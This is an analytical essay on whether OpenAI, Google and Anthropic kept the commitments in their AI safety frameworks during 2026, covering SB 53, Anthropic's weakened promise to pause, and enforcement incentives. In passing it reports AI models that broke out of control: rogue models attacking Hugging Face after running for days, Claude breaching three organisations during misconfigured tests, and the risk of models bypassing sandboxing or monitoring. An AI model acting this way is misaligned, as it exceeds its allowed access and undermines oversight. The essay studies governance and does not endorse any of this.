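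The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. The group argued that this broke both SB 53 and the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.

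The table's layout, with separate columns for the capability, the risk and the safeguards, explains the disagreement.

| Column | Entry for High cyber capability | Mentions autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | No |
| Risk | Attackers could do much more damage | No |
| Risk, continued | A model that can bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | Yes, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
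| Safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse, protection against misalignment, and help for cyberdefence | No |

The critics rely on the safeguards column, which has no autonomy condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI relies on the risk column, which includes the autonomy condition for the risk of a model escaping its controls. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk.

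OpenAI therefore did not invent the condition in February, and the critics overstate their case when they deny any ambiguity. But their reading of the requirement itself is the more natural one. In April 2025, ten months before anyone had a stake in this release, AI Lab Watch wrote in a summary that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

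Another table in the framework makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. For long-range autonomy, it lists the response of requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. If this requirement applies only to models with long-range autonomy, it already covers the case OpenAI describes, and the misalignment entry under cybersecurity adds little. But OpenAI calls the responses in this table "potential", so it may have wanted a firmer rule for cybersecurity.

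### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the trigger depends on long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

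The system card contains some evidence that supports the critics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to accept a confident denial that the model has long-range autonomy, though it does not show that the model could carry out a whole attack alone.

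OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy differently. It was not sure that the model had High cyber capability, but treated it as High because it "cannot rule out the possibility". It was also unsure about autonomy, but there it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

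The dispute is almost entirely about whether the trigger applied. If it did, OpenAI had not met the requirement. The company had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, but it reviewed activity after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require.

Calvin complained that OpenAI could have admitted the problem or amended the framework before the release. Instead, OpenAI explained the framework's intended meaning in the system card for the model that benefited from that interpretation. OpenAI promised to make the condition explicit in future versions of the framework, but apparently had not published a new version by early December.

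The July attack on Hugging Face raised the question again. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy because they had operated independently for days, and asked where the safeguards were now. The article includes no answer from OpenAI to his question. The attack involved newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it removes OpenAI's main reason for not applying the safeguards to the newer models.

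By August, OpenAI wrote that it monitored every use of its Astra model as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can prompt a security response that interrupts the model. On paper, this addresses the main weakness that OpenAI had admitted in February. But it came after the incident, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had carried out the rule on time.

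The July attack also led to a dispute over the higher, Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all thought the models appeared to qualify. Johnston acknowledged that the models might not meet one definition of Critical, which requires previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels", because the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. But a model also qualifies if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a well-defended target from only a high-level goal, and that definition does not mention severity.

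### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's dispute began a week after OpenAI's. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer about hard problems. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations when an update includes "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The version in force in February was the third, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) had announced the previous September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations covered it. After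 a follow-up question, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Google's first answer does not settle whether the trigger applied. A model can perform much better with more time to reason, even if its weights stay the same. Under the wording Gallagher quotes, an increase in performance is enough, whatever its source. A score increase of more than 50 points looks material. Google could respond that puzzle-solving is not a dangerous ability, unlike skill in areas such as biology and hacking. That would be a sensible reason to run only a few new tests, but Google would have needed some evidence that Deep Think had not also improved in those areas.

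The second answer matters more because it means Google may have done what the rule requires. The quoted rule is about conducting evaluations, but Gallagher's complaint is largely that nobody outside Google could see them. That would be a violation only if the framework also required Google to publish them. The two answers are compatible, because Google may have thought the old evaluations were sufficient and run more anyway.

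A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one. The timing is suggestive, but Gallagher offers no other evidence, and the Midas Project was a party to the dispute. Google could resolve most of the dispute by stating which model Deep Think used on 12 February and when Google finished the additional evaluations. Until then, the trigger is disputed, and it is unknown whether Google took the required action in time.

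### Anthropic's promises, by delivery

Many of the promises Anthropic made around version 3.0 of its policy are easier to check because they are for documents or reviews with a due date. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy. The following is based on the log as it stood on 26 May 2026, three months after version 3.0 took effect.

| Promise | Trigger | Evidence in the log | Status on 26 May 2026 |
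|---|---|---|---|
| A sabotage report for each frontier model clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | A new model | Report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February | Carried out for that model |
| Launch "moonshot" research projects | A Roadmap goal | Reported complete on 2 April | Carried out, by Anthropic's account |
| Write an internal report on data retention and safeguards | A Roadmap goal | Reported complete on 2 April | Carried out, by Anthropic's account |
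| A Risk Report every three to six months | The calendar | Changes to the rules, but no delivery dates | Six-month limit not yet reached |
| Outside review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | A request by the Trust | No request mentioned | No known trigger |
| A yearly outside review of procedures | The calendar | No completed review mentioned | Unknown |

The two completed goals came from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0. Anthropic reported both complete 37 days after that version took effect. Work finished that quickly was probably well under way when Anthropic set the goals, so they may have required little new work.

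These goals are also hard for outsiders to assess. Launching a research project is easier than getting a result from it. Anthropic wrote the data retention report for internal use, to identify how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Completing the report does not show that Anthropic made any of those changes. Anthropic has since replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them, which should be more informative, although a developer free to do this can also change the deadlines.

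The Risk Reports are a better test because their deadlines don't depend on a trigger that could be disputed, so a missing report would be a clear violation. Counting from 24 February, the six-month limit expired on 24 August 2026. By December, at least one report should have been published within that period, and the next is due within six months of that report. The log's entries up to May are too early to show whether Anthropic met the August deadline.

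Anthropic has also been changing the rules for these reports. Version 3.3, from 26 May, "refines" how Anthropic updates its assessment of an individual model between regular reports. Anyone checking whether a new model received such an update has to use the rule in force when the model was launched. METR's list of policies includes one more 2026 version than the log had in May, so the rules may have changed again.

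The yearly review of procedures should have left some record by now. Anthropic had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by May 2025, but a year later the log contained no mention of a completed review. Anthropic may have received one privately, since it did not necessarily promise to publish the reviews. If the yearly period restarted with version 3.0, the first review is not due until February 2027. Anthropic could settle the question by naming the reviewer and giving the review's date, even if it kept the findings confidential.

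Missing one of these deadlines might have no legal consequences. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. By that account, the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy are voluntary, and California can enforce only the vaguer document.

### When there is no public evidence

Missing evidence was also a problem when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

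Eleven companies scored zero because the researchers found no public disclosure that met their criteria, but those companies may still have protected their models. A company may have good reason to say little about its security, because a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. The scores are therefore good evidence of how much the companies disclosed, but weaker evidence of what they did.

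How much silence tells us depends on how likely the company would have been to publish evidence if it had kept the promise. Suppose that before looking we think there is a 50% chance that Birch kept a promise, and that Birch cannot publish convincing evidence of work it never did. Let *p* be the chance that it would have published evidence if it had done the work. If we then find nothing:

chance that Birch kept the promise = (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

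Finding no published evidence is a strong sign that Birch didn't do the work only if Birch usually publishes such evidence. If it does so 90% of the time, finding none reduces the chance that it did the work from 50% to about 9%. If it does so 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%.

By this reasoning, the missing result for xAI's 1-in-20 limit counts moderately against the company, because xAI published a table of other safety scores for the same model and could easily have added a good result on the benchmark. The lack of published evaluations for Deep Think also counts somewhat against Google, which issued a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. But the absence of Anthropic's data retention report is almost no evidence either way, because Anthropic never intended to publish it.

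Silence is also more informative after someone has asked the company a precise question it could answer without disclosing a secret. Google, for example, would reveal little by giving the date it finished testing Deep Think. No estimate is necessary when a company promised to publish a document. If the deadline has passed and the document is not public, the company has broken its promise, whatever work it did in private.

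## Following a weakened commitment into practice: Anthropic's pause commitment in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model able to cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). Anthropic's conduct over those nine months can be compared with the weaker text.

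### What version 3.0 changed and what it kept

Zhu counted 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated in this revision, but most of the public argument is about a few of them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares the old and new policies. The table combines their comparison with the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

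| Subject | Before | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by states (RAND Security Level 4) | Anthropic would need it at a higher capability threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
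| Models that automate AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at roughly the level of the old higher one |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic will "maintain or improve" them, whatever its competitors do |
| A competitor's better safeguard | No promise | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar or lower |

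The new threshold for AI research removed a duty that Anthropic might soon have faced, to write the affirmative case about misaligned models. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be still below the old threshold. But Anthropic also added a category for models that could sabotage its work, and promised to describe those models' abilities and its own monitoring in Risk Reports. The reports may contain some of what the affirmative case would have covered.

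A model reaches the new threshold when it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains how much progress that is. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the threshold would require that much in a single year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough. Version 3.1 also added a second way to reach the threshold, which is that Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

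Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models past this threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a close competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

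### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so Anthropic could make its own models safe without making the world much safer. If it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

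Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had:

1. Keep the promise and pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would fall behind other developers.
2. Keep the promise but use an exception in the old policy to go ahead anyway. Anthropic would then have a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot.
3. Drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

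They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They first reacted rather negatively to the revision, but they came to value the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The comparison may make the first option look worse than it is. Williams and Freund write elsewhere in the post that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have prompted governments or other companies to act. Anthropic might then have fallen behind by less than it feared. Williams and Freund also suggest intermediate options, such as promising minimum staffing for Anthropic's safety goals or requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

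The third option does not remove the second option's bad incentive either. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. But it must disclose in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. When the argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

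Williams and Freund also judged that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing mitigations. The policy's text supports this for the ASL-3 protections, which means the revision mainly weakened promises about the future. But they were assessing a policy that was a few weeks old, so they couldn't establish how well the protections worked or whether Anthropic would keep them up.

### Whether the old promise ever bound Anthropic

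Critics have accused Anthropic either of breaking a firm promise or of letting people believe the promise was firm when it never was.

Anthropic's wording supports the first accusation. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it wrote that it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the promises to pause as "implied", but he calls the move away from them the biggest change in the new version.

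The second accusation is based on a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this exception considerably, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although the company failed to correct people who thought otherwise.

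Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outsider can veto a change. The February revision shows that Anthropic could withdraw even its best-known promise without demonstrating that a competitor had met the footnote's conditions.

It is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than broke it. There is no public case of Anthropic training or releasing a model that the old text clearly required it to hold back, and by the company's own account the difficult situation had not yet come up. The withdrawal is still a fair reason for complaint, because people valued the promise as one that would hold when pausing became difficult, and Anthropic cancelled it when it thought that time was approaching.

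The need to comply with the old promise pushed Anthropic to develop its ASL-3 protections. When Anthropic backed out, it had to publish its reasons and lost the trust of some supporters. But the promise also gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, since admitting that it had could lead to a pause. This incentive could have mattered in a close call like the judgment about Opus 4.6, though nothing public shows that it influenced the result.

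### Anthropic's conduct from February to November

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did or disclosed |
|---|---|
| February to June | Held back Mythos, its most capable model at the time |
| 2 April | Published version 3.1, which states that it may pause even when no rule requires it |
| 30 July | Disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| Summer | Halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments |
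| 12 September | Amodei called on the industry to slow down |
| 22 September | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Told investors that it had delayed a training run by more than a month |
| 9 November | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Shares began trading |
| 30 November | Announced the training delay, a hold on general releases and a 14-day wait |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a scathing blog post about Anthropic, supplies several of these dates. It reports that Amodei said in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic may have decided to hold the model back before the revision, since both happened in February, but it continued to do so for months afterwards. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it and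 called it too dangerous for the public.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations that its remaining promises don't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. A company with no safety framework has the same freedom. The promise to "strongly consider" pausing commits Anthropic to slightly more, but it could consider a pause, reject it and still comply.

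Anthropic made the July disclosure after its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. They found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which Anthropic did not name. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These pauses followed a failure, so they are evidence of how Anthropic responds to failures, but weaker evidence that it would stop before one occurs.

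### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

News reports described the November announcement in different ways, partly because Anthropic had taken several measures at once. One was to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the relevant paragraph. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

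Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Tech Trenches describes this more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. Customers kept the models they already had, including the two Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

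As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's. No one can check whether Anthropic keeps to the wait until it finishes training another such model.

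Anthropic's changes to staffing and security are easier to connect to safety work than a later start date. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports the company's own account of these changes. Anthropic said it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It said it had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although that number means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

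### Did the weaker text predict less caution?

Williams and Freund warned in the spring that dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic held Mythos back until June, stopped some of its testing and training in the summer, and delayed a training run in the autumn. If these accounts are accurate, anyone who went further than Williams and Freund and predicted from the February text alone that Anthropic would hold back less often would have been wrong about this period.

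The three breaches are serious evidence of poor control but weak evidence about the revision. Neither the old promise to pause nor its removal had much to do with whether staff configured a test correctly. KTVU lists similar breaches in the same months by models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which Anthropic's revision cannot explain. A shared cause, such as capable agents in badly isolated tests, fits the evidence better.

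Anthropic's critics can also point out that it kept releasing models, including Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. This is awkward for Amodei, but a release is evidence of less caution only if the model had weaker safeguards than Anthropic would have required before, and the dates alone don't establish that.

A better objection is that Anthropic's precautions have to keep up with the danger. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of ordinary work would produce about as much progress as twelve weeks had the year before. A six-week delay therefore holds back more progress than it used to, but safety staff also have half as long to prepare for each improvement. Anthropic may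 have become more cautious than it was in February and still be less well prepared for its next model, but the public evidence can't show whether this is so.

### Does the November delay prove that the text did not matter?

Anthropic paused without the old promise, but how much discretion it kept is one reason to doubt that the promise was unnecessary. It chose the original start date, the length of the delay and the standard it must meet before starting, and it has not published a test that would show when it has met that standard. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see training begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

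Some evidence counts against that suspicion. In the document it filed for its share offering on 26 October, Anthropic had already written that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model to protect the weights from theft. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some real delay. But the filing doesn't show how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway.

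Anthropic can also easily reverse its decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time", so they were not yet rules. If Anthropic started training in December, it would contradict its chief executive's essay but would not obviously breach its policy.

Amodei writes in the essay that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that AI can't be built safely. He believes that it can, and argues that halting AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects Anthropic to notice if that belief is wrong. The old policy also relied on Anthropic's judgment, but it tied that judgment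 to written thresholds and safeguards.

Thezvi raises another reason for caution about voluntary measures. In September, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, but by November it was giving them less than promised, though still enough to be useful. Protecting trade secrets turned out to be expensive and annoying. The delay could likewise shrink if security work takes longer than Anthropic expects.

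### Public pressure and the cost of pausing

Public pressure might explain the delay better than Anthropic's principles, and pressure can fade. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

The protest and the coalition's statement cannot have caused the original decision, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October, weeks before either. They may have influenced how prominently Anthropic announced it. Earlier events, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July and the breaches by Anthropic's own models, could have influenced the decision. Amodei's September essay could have too, because it would be embarrassing for a chief executive to publicly ask the industry to slow down and then do nothing.

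It also matters how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI had also paused training in the autumn and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so Anthropic lost less ground than it would have if OpenAI had been working at full speed. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had little to do with the essay because, according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

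Anthropic's old promise mattered most for the opposite situation, in which competitors keep going and pausing would hurt the company. The November delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do then. Holding back Mythos is better evidence because, by Amodei's account, the company lost a good part of its lead by doing so. But Anthropic was ahead at the time, and a company may be more willing to let its lead shrink than to fall behind.

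### What the old text would have required

To know whether dropping the promise made a difference, we would need a case in which the old text clearly required something and compare it with what Anthropic did. No such case is public. The old policy could have had at least four different consequences for the model that Anthropic delayed in November:

- **No delay.** Anthropic might have concluded that the model would not cross a threshold requiring stronger safeguards.
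- **A similar delay.** Six weeks might have been enough to meet the required standard.
- **A much longer delay.** The model might have required security at RAND Security Level 4, and Anthropic might have needed many months to reach it.
- **Use of the exception.** Anthropic might have argued that a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and lowered its own.

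If the first or second is right, the revision reduced safety only a little in this instance. If the third is right, the six-week delay replaced a much stronger protection. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because the next model does not exist yet and Anthropic no longer has to assess its models against the old thresholds. That is itself a drawback of the revision. In February, readers learned that Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was below the level of an entry-level researcher. They have no equivalent judgment for the models that followed, although Tech Trenches notes that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

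The remaining promises probably didn't require the November delay either, at least as Anthropic worded them in version 3.1. They apply only to models past the new AI research threshold, which includes a doubling of AI progress compared with what would happen without much help from AI. METR estimated that the current pace was about 2 times the earlier one, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI. Without that help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI multiplied it by roughly 1.7, less than the required doubling. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 2.1, slightly over the threshold.

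This comparison is rough, because METR measured well-specified tasks and the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. Even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the first promise would apply only if the company had clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei's description of the race suggests that it had no such evidence. The second would apply only if there were strong evidence that all close competitors had contained their catastrophic risks, which is hard to believe after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than the text of its commitment required.

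Some of the missing evidence will come in January. Anthropic could publish the security and alignment standard it set in the autumn, the date it met that standard, and an outside evaluator's view of whether it did. If it begins training without publishing any of this, outsiders will know only that Anthropic was satisfied that it had met the standard.

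## What a weaker text changes when practice stays the same

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, then delayed a training run in November anyway. A defender of the revision could conclude that the wording never mattered, and could say the same of Alder, the invented developer that relaxed its rule but kept testing every two months. Nobody is less safe on the day such an edit takes effect. But a weaker text can still do harm later, in four ways:

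- The developer can cut back without breaking a rule.
- An auditor who has only the current text will take it as the baseline.
- Other developers may copy the weaker rule.
- Where the law obliges a developer to follow its own framework, a regulator can enforce less.

### Room to cut back later

A rule that a developer already exceeds matters only if the developer later wants to do less than the rule requires. Suppose there is a one in five chance each year that Alder runs short of staff and wants to cut its testing from six rounds to two. The old rule would have required at least four.

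expected loss = 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 0.4 rounds of tests a year

This assumes that Alder would have obeyed the old rule when short of staff. If it would have ignored the rule, or rewritten it that same week, the earlier edit made no difference. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that are hard to break or change.

Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Zhu records that Meta's 2026 revision changed this response from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and that Meta stated the change clearly in its changelog. To release such a model, Meta must now have strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. That condition is demanding, but Meta decides whether it has met it. If Meta had no such model when it made the revision, its practice stayed the same, and the difference will appear only when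 a model reaches the threshold.

### The auditor's baseline

As Zhu points out, an auditor who works from the current text alone accepts every unannounced change to it. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic replaced the old triggers for a comprehensive assessment with regular Risk Reports. It announced the new schedule but did not mention that it had dropped the compute trigger. An auditor could confirm that every report came out on time without learning that a large jump in compute used to require a new assessment.

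Giving the auditor the earlier versions too would solve this. In Europe, the AI Office already receives every update from the developers that signed the Code of Practice, so it could compare the versions itself.

### Weaker rules can spread

Williams and Freund say that many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They worry that other developers will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

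In Zhu's records, Naver twice appears to have copied Anthropic. Nine months after Anthropic first adopted its three-month interval and fourfold compute trigger for evaluations, Naver set itself a goal of evaluating quarterly, or sooner if performance grew sixfold. Anthropic dropped its rule in February 2026, and in July Naver replaced its own with assessments before and after launch.

The other sequence concerns exceptions for competition. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind began allowing comparisons with competitors' risks in September 2025. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement and a promise to stay more protective than the competitor, so a developer that copies a rule may also improve it. The order of events doesn't prove copying, because all three companies faced the same competition.

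Weaker safety frameworks could also weaken legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers American state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed and that more modest ones resembling industry practice became law. If lawmakers mostly require what companies already do, they will find it harder to require a practice that companies have stopped promising and later stopped following.

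### How enforcement can make a text vaguer

California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise less:

1. The law requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves much of the content to the developer.
2. If the developer promises to test every three months, the Attorney General can prove a violation with two dates.
3. If it promises to test "as appropriate", almost no schedule would violate the promise.
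4. The developer expects to run the same tests either way, so the precise wording adds legal risk and brings it little benefit.
5. It chooses the vaguer wording, and the text becomes weaker while the tests continue.

Suppose Alder's framework contains 40 promises that an outsider could check, and Alder has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. It can expect 0.8 violations a year, or at most $800,000 in penalties at $1 million each. If it rewrites 30 of the promises so vaguely that it can't break them, the figure falls to $200,000. The rewrite reduces Alder's legal risk from the Attorney General without changing how much testing it does.

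Amendments to the bill reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. Even so, a small penalty can give a company reason to word its framework vaguely, because doing so takes almost no effort and a court case would also bring bad publicity and demands for internal records. Restoring the $10 million cap without specifying what frameworks must contain could lead developers to keep their promises more carefully or to promise less.

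Enforcement so far offers little guidance on how precise a promise must be for a developer to be in breach of it. The Attorney General has not confirmed any investigation of the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court has ruled on his November lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. Anthropic said it would use this document to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

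Supporters of the law could reasonably have expected it to hold Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited that policy as an example of the practices the law would formalize, and said developers would have to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". But Anthropic then offered a different framework for this purpose, which Gallagher considers much thinner. Gallagher writes that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because the document was "designed to be easy to pass".

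Anthropic removed its security-audit plan from its voluntary policy, and the compliance framework keeps only the statement that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This supports part of this criticism, because a narrow or late review would be hard to call a violation of that statement. But California could act if Anthropic ended independent review altogether, whereas it could not act over a purely voluntary plan.

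Anthropic's separate compliance framework is consistent with a legal incentive to limit its liability, but doesn't prove that this was the motive. Regulators have their own risk categories and definitions, which is a reasonable motive for a separate document. The separation may even have protected the voluntary policy, because Anthropic might have removed more detail from it if California could have enforced all of it. The incentive also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic, two months later, dropped its promise to pause, since that promise was in the voluntary policy.

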